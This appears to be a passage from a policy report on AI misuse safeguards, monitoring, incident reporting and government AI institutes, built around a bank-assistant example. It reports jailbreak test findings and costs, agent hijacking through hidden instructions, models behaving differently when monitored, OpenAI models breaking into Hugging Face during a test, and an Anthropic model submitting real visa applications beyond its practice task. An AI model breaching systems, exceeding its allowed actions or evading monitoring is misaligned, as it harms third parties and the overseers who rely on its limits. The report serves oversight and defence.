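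The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed an additional practice: developers would keep checking how well their countermeasures work, study why some fail and share what they learn. This would help more than a longer list of measures, because a developer's own records of failure are probably the best source of evidence for the last column of the table.

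### How to test a safeguard

A safeguard's failure rate depends on who is trying to get past it, so testers have to imitate the people it is supposed to stop. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, recommends a five-step process. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* would apply to the supplier fraud roughly as follows:

1. The developer states a requirement. "Fraud is against our terms" becomes "safeguards must prevent a criminal group without AI specialists from using the model to impersonate suppliers".
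2. It describes its safeguards. Some keep criminals out, others stop criminals who already have access from getting harmful help, and maintenance measures keep both kinds working.
3. It gathers evidence, such as the results of red-team exercises, and asks a third party to collect or review some of it.
4. It plans regular reassessments, because people will find new ways round the safeguards.
5. It decides whether the evidence and the plan justify the claim that the safeguards meet the requirement and will continue to do so.

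The institute also published a template of questions for developers to answer. The process doesn't cover model theft or set a pass mark, but two developers who followed it would produce evidence in a similar form.

The quality of that evidence depends on the quality of the red team. In Practice 4.2 of AI 800-1, the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends choosing testers for their expertise and independence from the developer, and giving them a clear goal and a reason to reach it. If they have less time or skill than real criminals, the developer can compensate by giving them more access or an easier task. A substitute task should be no harder than the real one, or the testers' failure will make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

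Developers still have to use test results to make a decision. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), which the UK AI Security Institute wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT, shows one way to do this. Red-teamers with at least the means of a typical novice try to get a model's help with harmful requests chosen by experts. The developer plots the number of requests each tester completes against the time spent getting past the safeguards. According to the institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, the developer then puts these results into an "uplift model", which estimates how much the extra effort would discourage misuse in the real world.

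Suppose a model without safeguards would add six successful frauds a year, and the limit is three. If the red team needs 40 hours to get past the safeguards and three quarters of criminals would give up before then, the model adds 1.5 frauds and passes. If only 40% would give up, it adds 3.6 and fails. The red team can measure the 40 hours but not the share of criminals who would give up, so a reviewer should look hardest at the evidence for that share.

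Companies also report their tests in different ways. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between models. Its seven recommendations include that developers use shared benchmarks and publish the share of harmless requests their safeguards block. Without that figure, a company could get an excellent score by refusing almost every request.

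GovAI also wants separate results for each major way of offering a model, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms. If the bank bought its assistant's model through a cloud company, for example, a test of the developer's own chat app might cover filters that the bank's version lacks. GovAI recommends access programmes for vetted researchers whose legitimate work resembles misuse, with extra oversight where the developer relaxes the model's restrictions.

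### Recent test results

Safeguards have improved a great deal, but unevenly. According to *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the British government's December 2025 summary of its institute's findings, testers could bypass the safeguards of every system to some extent. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules, rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours.

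In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reported that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content. More capable models were not much harder to jailbreak, as differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance. Davies attributed the gains in resistance to engineering investment. A bank therefore can't assume that the newest model is the best protected, or that strong safeguards against biological weapons will help prevent fraud.

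In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably for chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every attack, and FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for either below an estimated $14,000. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, and the costs differed by a factor of more than 100.

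All four models took the same tests, so the gap between them is more informative than a comparison with the British results, which came from different testers and methods. If a model resisted every attack, that shows only that these testers, with the resources they had, did not succeed.

A price of $14,000 would put off most amateurs, but a gang that makes $1 million from each successful fraud could easily afford it. If that gang shared its discovery, the next would pay much less. A developer therefore needs to know how quickly it can repair a weakness as well as how much the weakness costs to find.

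Companies increasingly depend on these safeguards to justify releasing a model. ailabwatch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* reports that four companies have acknowledged that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and have responded with safeguards. It considers the published evidence from OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, fairly good. But it argues that stopping misuse of a hosted model is much easier than later problems, such as preventing governments from stealing the weights, so current performance is a worrying sign.

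In March 2025, NIST researcher Apostol Vassilev told reporters that attacks on AI were more numerous and more powerful than the available mitigations (Nextgov/FCW, *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks*, 2025). In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems, that supports continuously monitoring and updating the security of AI systems. This suggests that guidance should set an expiry date for the results of every safeguard test.

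NIST's draft SP 2400-102, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), classifies attacks on AI systems and describes corresponding mitigations. It sorts attacks by the stage of the system's life cycle and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The new edition focuses on agents, and NIST is taking comments until 18 December 2026. The bank and its supplier could use the draft's terms to describe failures to each other, but they would still need to test how often a mitigation works.

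### Layers that fail together

Since every safeguard misses something, developers usually combine several. Suppose a model's training to refuse, a filter on requests and a filter on answers all stand between criminals and a fraudulent message, and each misses 10% of attempts. If they fail independently, the share of attempts that gets past all three is:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now suppose that 2% of attempts exploit a weakness shared by all three layers, perhaps because the developer built them from the same language model. All of those attempts get through, along with 0.1% of the rest:

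0.02 + (0.98 × 0.001) = 0.021, or about 2.1%.

The shared weakness makes the system let through 21 times as many attempts. Adding a fourth layer that had the same weakness and missed 10% of other attempts would barely help, because 2.0% of all attempts would still get through. Halving the shared weakness instead would reduce the total to 1.1%.

Testing the layers separately would not reveal the problem. Each layer would miss about 12% of attempts instead of 10%, and an assessor who multiplied the three results would estimate that less than 0.2% of attempts get past all three. If the assessor tested the whole system with 200 realistic attempts, there would be a nearly 99% chance that at least one got through. The UK institute acknowledges that testing all safeguards at once is often impractical, and its example safety case combines separate results instead. Guidance could recommend that developers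 who combine results this way explain what they assumed about shared failures and check the assumption with a smaller test of the complete system.

Even if the 2.1% figure is correct now, it may rise, because criminals copy methods that work. If half of all attempts eventually exploited the shared weakness, about half would succeed, even with the same safeguards.

The best second layer depends on different things from the first. The bank's extra login and its scan for personal data, for example, might both use the same customer database. If that database has merged two customers with the same name, both checks could approve an answer that shows one customer the other's account. A phone call to a supplier has little in common with the safeguards inside an AI model, so it is likely to catch frauds that they miss.

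### Models with open weights

Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download, run and modify it. People who run the model themselves can leave out the developer's filters, and the developer cannot recall or update their copies. Davies reported that open-weight models were about 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

The larger difference is how long a mistake lasts. Suppose a model whose safeguards have failed adds six frauds a year. If the developer hosts the model and repairs the weakness after a month, the failure adds half a fraud. If the weights are public and criminals use them for three years, it adds 18.

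Several measures in Appendix B apply to open models. A developer can filter the training data, use training methods that make safeguards harder to remove, and offer the model as a hosted service before publishing the weights. After publication, it can collect reports of misuse and work with hosting platforms to deal with versions intended for harm. Practice 4.2 also recommends considering what a red team could do with direct access to the weights, which is the appropriate test for an open release.

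The argument for asking a lot of these developers is that they cannot undo publication and the harm may fall on people who had no say in it. On this view, a developer should assume that its safeguards will fail and leave a wide margin for error. If its limit is three extra frauds and it estimates six without safeguards, it could offer a hosted version but should keep the weights private.

Open models have benefits that support asking less of their developers. A bank can run an open model on its own computers and keep customers' records in the building, and outside researchers can study the model without anyone's permission. Releasing a model may also add little risk if criminals can already download an equally capable one. And requiring developers to monitor every copy would amount to a ban on open models, because nobody can do that.

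It seems reasonable to expect developers to do thorough work before publishing a model, but not to control it afterwards. Any developer of a highly capable model can test how dangerous the model becomes without safeguards, compare it with models already public, and publish its reasons for releasing it. A developer that cites similar public models to justify a release should have to show that they are equivalent to its own.

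Developers should be asked to do more when society would be less able to cope with a mistake. Businesses can respond to more convincing fraud by checking payments more carefully, and victims can sometimes recover their money. A model that gave substantial help with a biological weapon could do far more damage before defences improved. In that case, the developer should keep the weights private until it has good evidence that people could not restore the dangerous ability by modifying the model.

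## Monitoring and incident handling

A bank's tests of its assistant and safeguards show only how they performed when tested. After launch, the risk can change because the supplier updates the model, customers start asking for tax advice, or fraudsters find new methods, leaving the original assessment out of date. The assessment may also have been wrong from the start if the tests did not resemble real use.

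Monitoring means measuring a system while it is in use. It reduces risk only if someone uses the results to revise the risk estimate, compares the new estimate with the risk tolerance, and acts if it exceeds the tolerance.

### What the June 2026 proof means

Assessments expire partly because attackers keep looking for ways around safeguards. NIST concludes from a mathematical proof it announced in June 2026 that no finite set of protections can withstand every hostile request, and that adding a rule after each failure will never complete the set. The proof draws on Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved. *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) treats an AI system's protections as a similar set of rules for checking users' requests, and shows that no such set can verify every truth about the forbidden requests.

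The proof does not show how many such requests exist or how long an attacker would need to find one. It applies both to a system that testers can defeat in minutes and to one that resists them for years, so it is no reason to give up on safeguards. It also covers only systems that hold something an attacker could extract. If the bank cuts off the assistant's access to account records, no request to the assistant can retrieve them.

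The unverifiable truth in the proof concerns the length of the shortest program that could generate a request, not whether the request is harmful, so it takes a further argument to show that an attack can succeed. But the case for updating safeguards doesn't depend on the proof, since British government testers had already found ways past every system they examined.

Vassilev recommends searching constantly for new attacks, updating protections against them, and preparing to limit the damage and recover quickly. The aim is to make an attack require more resources than attackers have. Vassilev counts monitoring among the protections, so a monitor that nobody updates is vulnerable to new attacks, like any other fixed safeguard.

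### NIST's survey of monitoring

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (NIST AI 800-4), published in March 2026, surveys the problems with monitoring but contains no procedure for doing it. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) started with 23 papers and drafted a set of categories. NIST then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 federal specialists, one with 26 outside specialists and one with 157 people. The literature review grew to 87 papers, partly through participants' suggestions. Two reviewers sorted the workshop comments by type of monitoring and type of problem, and the team classified extracts from the papers in the same way.

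The result is six kinds of monitoring. For each, the table shows how it applies to the bank and gives one of the obstacles that Rao and colleagues found.

| Kind | What the bank might track | Obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | How often the assistant misquotes a charge | Verified correct answers are often late, costly or unavailable |
| Operational | Delays and breakdowns | Logs are scattered across different systems |
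| Human factors | Whether customers understand the answers | Most people ignore surveys, and unhappy customers are likelier to reply |
| Security | Attempts to see other people's records | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Whether answers meet legal requirements | Rules change and vary from place to place |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether some groups of customers lose more than others | Harm spread over thousands of people may not show up in any single case |

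Other obstacles affect all six kinds. Participants said that trusted guidelines were lacking, that it was often unclear what to monitor, and that organisations might have no plan for handling an anomaly. Developers, hosting companies and deployers each see only part of what happens, and employees may use AI through personal accounts that their employer cannot see. Suppliers release new features faster than customers can work out how to monitor them. Monitoring also needs scarce experts, and some customers won't pay for it.

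Nobody recorded the workshops, so the quotations come from notes, and the counts show what these participants raised rather than how common each problem is. Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, so Rao and colleagues think researchers may have neglected the subject. They did not test which kinds of monitoring work. One participant asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?", and they left open how often to check, along with other basic questions such as who should monitor and who should fix the problems found.

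### How much a clean sample rules out

Suppose the bank's supplier runs the same assistant for many banks and handles 50 million conversations a year. Reviewers read 10,000 of them, chosen at random, and find no case in which the assistant disclosed a customer's details to someone else. If the true rate were 0.03%, or three in 10,000, the chance of finding none would be:

(1 − 0.0003)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05, or 5%.

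At 95% confidence, the reviewers can therefore rule out only rates above about 0.03%. In 50 million conversations, that rate would mean 15,000 disclosures. The true number could be far lower, or even zero, but the sample is too small to show that. This upper limit assumes that reviewers recognise every disclosure they read. If they miss half, the limit doubles to 30,000.

To lower the upper bound to 100 disclosures a year, reviewers would have to read 1.5 million conversations without finding a disclosure. At a minute per conversation, that would take 12 full-time reviewers a year.

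The bank can do better by reviewing the conversations where the harm could occur. Only 5,000 of its monthly conversations involve account records, and one person could read all of those in about half a working month. The bank still needs to review a smaller random sample of the rest, because a targeted search will miss problems that nobody thought to look for.

### What to record and when to review

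Monitoring records should include the model version, its settings, the safeguards in use and the systems the model could access, so that staff can tell which assessment a result belongs to. They should also include the total number of conversations and how staff chose the ones they checked. Staff can estimate an error rate from 12 errors found in 10,000 randomly chosen conversations, but not from 12 complaints, because most customers who receive a wrong answer never complain.

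The bank should decide before launch what will trigger a review. Suppose staff check 10,000 random conversations each quarter. At the launch test's rate of 0.6 wrong answers per 1,000, they would expect to find six. The board's limit is equivalent to ten, so the bank sets the trigger at ten. If the true rate is still 0.6 per 1,000, chance alone will trigger a review in about one of every 12 quarters. If the true rate has doubled to 1.2 per 1,000, which is over the limit, the sample will trigger a review about three times in four. A lower trigger would miss fewer real problems but cause more false alarms.

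Some events should trigger a review without any counting:

| Trigger | First response | Who acts | What to reassess |
|---|---|---|---|
| The supplier plans to replace the model | Repeat the launch tests before the change | The assistant's owner | Every result that came from the old model |
| The assistant discloses a customer's details | Suspend its access to records | A duty manager, at any hour | The likelihood of disclosure, and whether safeguards share a fault |
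| Customers start using it for tax advice | Block or formally permit the use | The owner and the compliance team | The list of hazards |
| Another bank reports a failure | Search the logs for the same pattern | The security team | The likelihood of that failure |

The duty manager needs the authority to act without waiting for a committee, and someone outside the sales team should decide when to restore access.

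### Revising the estimate

For common errors, the bank can replace the rate from its launch test with the rate from its random samples. Disclosures are too rare for that, so the bank has to combine its original estimate with a small number of events.

The bank expected one disclosure every 42 years with a second login and a scan for personal data, provided the two safeguards failed independently. Suppose that at launch it was 90% confident that the failures were independent, and saw a 10% chance that both safeguards relied on the same faulty database, which would mean one disclosure every two years. Weighting the two rates by these probabilities gives about one disclosure every 14 years, which is within the board's limit of one every ten years.

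Then a disclosure occurs in the first year. The chance of at least one was 2.4% if the safeguards are independent and 39% if they share a fault. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in light of new evidence, gives the new probability of a shared fault:

(0.10 × 0.393) ÷ (0.10 × 0.393 + 0.90 × 0.0235) = 0.65.

A shared fault is now more likely than not. The expected rate rises to about one disclosure every three years, which is over the limit. A year without a disclosure would have lowered the probability of a shared fault only from 10% to about 6%.

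The result depends heavily on the bank's initial confidence that the safeguards were independent. If that had been 99%, the same disclosure would have raised the probability of a shared fault to only 14%, and the expected rate would still be just within the limit. The bank should therefore record its confidence, with reasons, before launch. It should also inspect the database after any disclosure, because finding the fault would be better evidence than a probability calculated from the formula.

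In *CENTRY*, Banerjee and Raju (2026) propose software that would continually update risk estimates. It would predict how an AI system should behave, measure any departure from the prediction, and estimate how much of the risk comes from the data, the hardware or the model. It could then adjust the system to keep total risk within a budget. The mathematical guarantees depend on stated assumptions, and someone still has to define the harm and set the budget. The basic version does not treat changes in how customers or criminals behave as a separate source of risk, though Banerjee and Raju allow for adding more sources.

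### Preparing for incidents

At a NIST workshop on AI incidents in May 2026, attended by more than 400 people, Raunak and Cihon proposed dividing incidents into attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction (*AI Incident Management*, 2026). At the bank, the security team would normally handle attacks, such as a fraudster tricking the assistant into revealing records, and the assistant's owner would handle malfunctions, such as a misquoted charge. The bank may not know at first which kind of incident a disclosure is, so the security team and the owner both need to be involved from the start.

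NIST published its report on the workshop, IR 8621, in November. The report covers gaps in preparedness and response and lists several areas for future work, including updating NIST's guidelines on cybersecurity incidents, last revised in April 2025 (NIST, 2025), and exploring new resources to help model developers prepare. Many companies that use AI are probably unprepared too. In *Thought for the week*, a lawyer's opinion article, Hengesbaugh (2026) observes that many organisations have well-developed plans for cyberattacks but few have updated them for AI incidents.

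NIST's list also includes evidence collection. If the bank's supplier deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer complains after 60, nobody may be able to establish what the assistant disclosed or why. Keeping a copy of the old settings also matters because staff can't reproduce a failure on a model the supplier has since replaced.

NIST also wants to clarify which responsibilities belong to developers, deployers and users. The bank knows which customers to warn, but the supplier may hold the logs, and perhaps only the model's developer can correct the fault. Until there is better guidance, the bank can specify in its contracts who keeps which records, who can suspend the service and how quickly each company must tell the others about a problem.

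Raunak and Cihon's plan for guidance on misuse and malfunction concentrates on national security and public safety. That priority is reasonable, but the guidance could leave out the ordinary failures that most businesses will face. *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) summarises ten voluntary practices that NIST and two security agencies issued in October 2026. These practices cover incidents during training and evaluation.

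### Sharing what went wrong

One organisation's incident can reveal a risk that others have missed. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test in the summer of 2026, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms. Evidence of those incidents already existed, but nobody had known to look for it.

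Incidents that cause no harm can be informative too. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes an Anthropic model that was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications this way in May and August. The State Department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode.

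Formal rules can miss such cases. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation.

In October the White House's AI task force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and put a defence official in charge of designing a process. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) points out that at the end of November companies were still deciding how, when and what to report.

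Company reports also cannot cover every incident, because a developer has no logs from copies of an open model that other people run. This supports Matias and Zhang's case for independent reporting on open models and agents. Public databases partly fill the gap, but Rao and colleagues found that the databases use different criteria, and a workshop participant complained that they depend on news coverage. The number of incidents they list is therefore a poor guide to how often AI systems fail.

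### Privacy and cost

Monitoring can itself cause harm. A bank that stores every conversation for review creates a new collection of private information that someone could steal or misuse. Rao and colleagues describe a trade-off in which summaries protect customers' privacy better than full transcripts but may hide the cause of a failure. Even with names removed, times and account activity can still identify someone. The bank can reduce the danger by limiting who reads transcripts and deleting them after a fixed period, with a longer period for those connected with an incident.

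The cost of checking may also exceed the benefit. At a minute per conversation and $40 an hour, checking 10,000 conversations costs about $6,700 a quarter, while misquoted charges at the launch error rate cost customers only about $720. That much human review would be hard to justify for misquoted charges alone, and the bank could use software to compare most quoted charges with the price list. Reading the 5,000 monthly conversations that involve account records costs about $3,300 a month, which is easier to defend because one disclosure costs $50,000 and may point to a fault that will cause more disclosures.

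Sharing incident reports takes little extra work because each organisation contributes what it already knows. If 100 banks use the same assistant and each has one accidental disclosure every three years, each bank sees an isolated accident, but together they have about 33 a year, enough to reveal a common cause. A useful report needs the model version, the assistant's permissions, the sequence of events, the harm and the correction, but seldom a customer's name or the full transcript.

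Companies still have reasons not to report incidents, including lawsuits, trade secrets and embarrassment. A reporting duty could discourage them from looking for problems, because they would have to disclose what they found. US aviation has reduced a similar problem with a confidential reporting system that NASA runs separately from the regulator. An AI version could accept confidential reports of near misses and publish the lessons without naming the company. Companies should still report serious harm to a public authority with the power to investigate, because the people affected have a right to know what happened.

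## Government institutes as sources of guidance

Good guidance depends partly on information that banks, their suppliers and standards committees cannot easily get. Since 2023, several governments have set up institutes to test advanced AI. They also write technical guidance for other organisations.

### What an institute can add

In the supplier-fraud example, ten developers each add a little to the risk, one after another. A developer preparing a release cannot test its competitors' unreleased models, so it cannot tell how much the next few models will add in total. A government institute could measure this if all the developers gave it access and it used the same test each time.

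The US centre already has some of this access. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that testers can measure what a model can do when it doesn't refuse. NIST explained in slides from March 2026 that some developers also waive their terms of service to let the centre's staff attack the safeguards.

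Governments also have information about attackers that they cannot publish. The US centre chairs the TRAINS taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), whose members include the National Security Agency, the Pentagon, the National Institutes of Health and the departments of energy and homeland security. A government investigator might know, for example, that criminals make 400 fraud attempts a year when a developer has assumed 200. The institute could base its advice on the more accurate figure without revealing the source, but outside readers could not verify it.

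Government institutes do not sell AI models, whereas many of the experts on standards committees work for companies that do. Institutes therefore have a stronger claim to neutrality when they compare products, but governments have interests too. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the US centre's duties, which include assessing rival countries' AI, guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and helping to ensure US dominance of international standards.

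### The US centre under three names

The Biden administration announced the U.S. AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and placed it within NIST. In August 2024 the institute announced testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. The institute and its British counterpart later tested models before release. Its main guidance was AI 800-1, the draft on misuse.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He told it to write guidelines on the security of AI systems, help industry develop voluntary standards and act as companies' main point of contact in government. By March 2026, the centre had five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, making deployment secure, and protecting American AI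 from adversaries. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) welcomed the 2025 change for its attention to security and model evaluation, but wanted lawmakers to give the centre enough resources and authority.

The centre became CAISSI in autumn 2026, after the president's order on "super intelligence". Lutnick's instructions remain in its published remit, so the second renaming seems to have changed little on paper. Its leadership has changed more. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired them within days, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). NIST's head has since also served as acting director.

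The White House has also become more involved in the centre's daily work. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, described a plan for three senior officials to report to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both to co-manage the centre about six months earlier.

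The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Congress had allowed up to $10 million for the original institute in 2024, so the renamings appear to have made little difference to its funding. If a researcher costs $250,000 a year with overheads, this would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers. In March 2026 NIST asked its advisory committee how it could recruit AI researchers faster.

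The centre's choice of subjects has changed more. In NIST's list of its publications, the Safety Institute's entries include the misuse guidelines, a joint test with the UK and work on agents. Later entries include several evaluations of models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Z.ai, and an agreement to help the General Services Administration evaluate AI that federal agencies may buy. The White House's AI Action Plan had recommended research on whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. The centre also continued its general work on measurement, with the documents on benchmarks, statistics and monitoring.

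The published results can therefore be lopsided. The centre names Chinese models in public reports but often shares its findings on American models confidentially with their developers. A bank that relied on the public reports could read about a Chinese model's weaknesses and wrongly assume that an American rival had none.

### The testing agreements

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements cover tests before release, assessments afterwards and joint research, and allow testing in classified settings. The centre had also renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan.

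NIST describes any product improvements that result from this testing as voluntary. If the centre found that a model would add six successful frauds a year, when the developer had estimated two, it could explain its finding to the developer and inform other agencies. However, NIST does not mention any power under the agreements to delay the release.

The centre has separate research agreements with organisations such as METR, RAND, SecureBio and Carnegie Mellon University. These give it access to private benchmarks and to data on how AI is spreading, and allow it to share benchmarks it has improved.

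Outsiders benefit most when the centre publishes its methods. Its staff studied agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. They built a replica of Google's office software and used language models to fill it with thousands of realistic files. They published early findings in January 2025, and anyone can use the improved test code. A bank whose AI assistant reads customers' emails could adapt that test without access to any unreleased model.

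### The Information Technology Laboratory and the consortium

NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not CAISI, leads the AI RMF. The laboratory develops ways to measure whether AI systems are trustworthy and resources to help others decide how to use them. CAISI's guidance, which includes the AI 800 documents, is mostly for companies that train or test advanced models. A bank with an AI customer assistant will usually get more use from the laboratory's work.

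This division gives the AI RMF some protection, because losing a director at the centre need not delay the framework's revision. But the laboratory and the centre both follow White House priorities. The AI Action Plan names NIST in more than 25 actions, one of which is to remove passages from the AI RMF.

Outside organisations contribute through a consortium that NIST announced in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It brought together more than 280 members. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, gave it a new emphasis on innovation and adoption, and invited more organisations to join. The National (2026) opened its report with the removal of "safety" from the name. FedScoop described the new scope as part of a continuing trend away from safety.

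The list of task groups only partly supports that reading. One group restarts earlier work on chemical and biological security, and another is developing tools to assess AI's risks and impacts. A group run with IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research body, will look for ways to address misinformation, leaks of sensitive information and faulty reasoning. NIST is studying misinformation in its consortium while under instructions to delete references to misinformation from the AI RMF.

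Under NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, members can describe their participation only in a set paragraph, and NIST reviews outside articles, such as opinion pieces, before publication. NIST has good reason to control marketing, since a company could present membership as an endorsement of its products, but the same rules could discourage members from publicly criticising a draft they think is weak.

### How a document reaches its final form

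A guideline may begin with a request for information. For planned guidance on agent security, the centre asked about new threats, ways to measure security and methods of limiting what an agent can access. It received about 400 submissions and held a workshop. After this stage, staff write a draft, publish it for comment and revise it, sometimes more than once. The table shows how long NIST's main AI documents have taken since the first full draft.

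| Document | First draft | Position on 5 December 2026 | Time since first draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI RMF 1.0 | March 2022 | Final, January 2023 | Took 10 months |
| Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1) | April 2024 | Final, July 2024 | Took 3 months |
| Misuse risk (AI 800-1) | July 2024 | Second draft, January 2025 | 28 months so far |
| Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) | December 2025 | Preliminary draft; comments closed 30 January | About 12 months so far |
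| Benchmark evaluations (AI 800-2) | Early 2026 | Draft; comments closed 31 March | About 10 months so far |
| Public AI documentation (Zero Draft) | July 2026 | Draft; comments closed 16 September | About 4 months so far |
| TEVV-Athlon (AI 200-2) | By 10 August 2026 | Draft; comments closed 6 October | About 4 months so far |
| AI data centre security (SP 800-239) | By September 2026 | Draft; comments closed 25 September | At least 2 months so far |
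| Uplift (SP 2400-801) | 24 November 2026 | Draft; comments open until 22 February | Under 1 month so far |

The lower rows do not yet show a delay. The American National Standards Institute's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) announced the TEVV-Athlon draft only in August, and NIST's *AI Data Center Security Analysis* was open for comment into late September. NIST has allowed 90 days for comment on the uplift draft.

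Both finished documents in the table had deadlines set outside NIST. Congress allowed two years for the AI RMF, and President Biden's executive order allowed 270 days for the Generative AI Profile. The misuse guidelines (AI 800-1) came from the same order, but it has since been revoked, leaving them without a deadline. Deadlines can produce hasty work, but without one, nobody has to explain why the guidelines have remained a draft for two years.

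The centre has finished some reports, such as AI 800-3 on statistics and AI 800-4 on monitoring. Each analyses a problem, so NIST did not have to decide what every organisation should do about it. The three sets of recommended practices that the centre has released for public comment (AI 800-1, AI 800-2 and SP 2400-801) are all still drafts.

### Handing a draft to a standards body

NIST also drafts standards for other organizations to finish. In its Zero Drafts project, launched in March 2025, it writes as complete a standard as it can and then proposes it to a private standards body. According to NIST, people wanted AI standards quickly but also wanted them to reflect a much wider range of expertise than standards committees usually have. These aims conflict because consulting more people takes longer. NIST hopes that consulting widely before it submits a draft will leave the committee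 with less to debate.

NIST asks the public which topics to cover, publishes an outline of each, and then writes and revises a draft. It looks for topics that have enough science behind them and do not duplicate an existing standards project. For the pilot, it chose public documentation of AI models and datasets, and a general approach to testing. It set aside two other candidates, the vocabulary of AI systems and technical measures for synthetic content.

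The documentation text, the project's first full draft, came out in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026) describes it as a set of templates for recording comparable information about models and datasets, with advice on common trade-offs. NIST expects templates to be particularly useful to organisations that lack the resources to design their own. If two suppliers filled in the same template, the bank could quickly see that one had left out its test results for Spanish. The draft on testing was still an outline at the end of July.

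NIST needed almost 17 months to produce one full draft. ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication. If NIST submitted the documentation text to ISO in January 2027 and ISO took the usual time, the standard would appear in early 2030, almost five years after the project began. A thorough draft should shorten the committee stage, but committee members can rewrite or reject it. Organisations can use the draft templates now.

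### Britain, Singapore and the European Union

The British institute also began as an AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, and became the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2025, four months before the US institute changed its name. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, like CAISSI, relies on companies to give it access to their models voluntarily. Its larger budget may help explain why it has published more practical material on safeguards, including principles for testing them, a template for developers and an example safety case.

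Singapore's AI Safety Institute is part of Nanyang Technological University. Some of its guidance concerns complete AI systems, which matter more to most businesses than the models inside them. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises the Singapore institute's advice to identify the relevant risks, build a realistic test environment with representative data, and combine scoring by fixed rules, language models and people. This approach suits the bank because its assistant could misquote a charge if someone had loaded last year's price list, even if the model were excellent.

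The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, combines guidance with enforcement. The Commission oversaw the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, and since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers change a company's incentive to be open. A developer that suspects its model adds six frauds a year could ask CAISSI or UK AISI for help at little risk. If it told the AI Office, the same officials might later decide whether it had broken the law, so it might prefer to say no more than the law requires. Institutes without such powers therefore probably learn more from cooperative companies. But a regulator like the AI Office can demand evidence that a developer would rather keep to itself,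 which gives it a better chance of learning something from uncooperative companies.

The AI Office's dual role also gives its guidance more force. A company can ignore AI 800-1 without answering to anyone, but if it signs the Code and then ignores part of it, it has to deal with the AI Office, which supervises signatories.

### The international network

The US, UK, Singaporean and EU bodies all belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, along with those of Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya and South Korea. The network first met in San Francisco in November 2024, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and changed its name at a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. The UK became coordinator at the same time.

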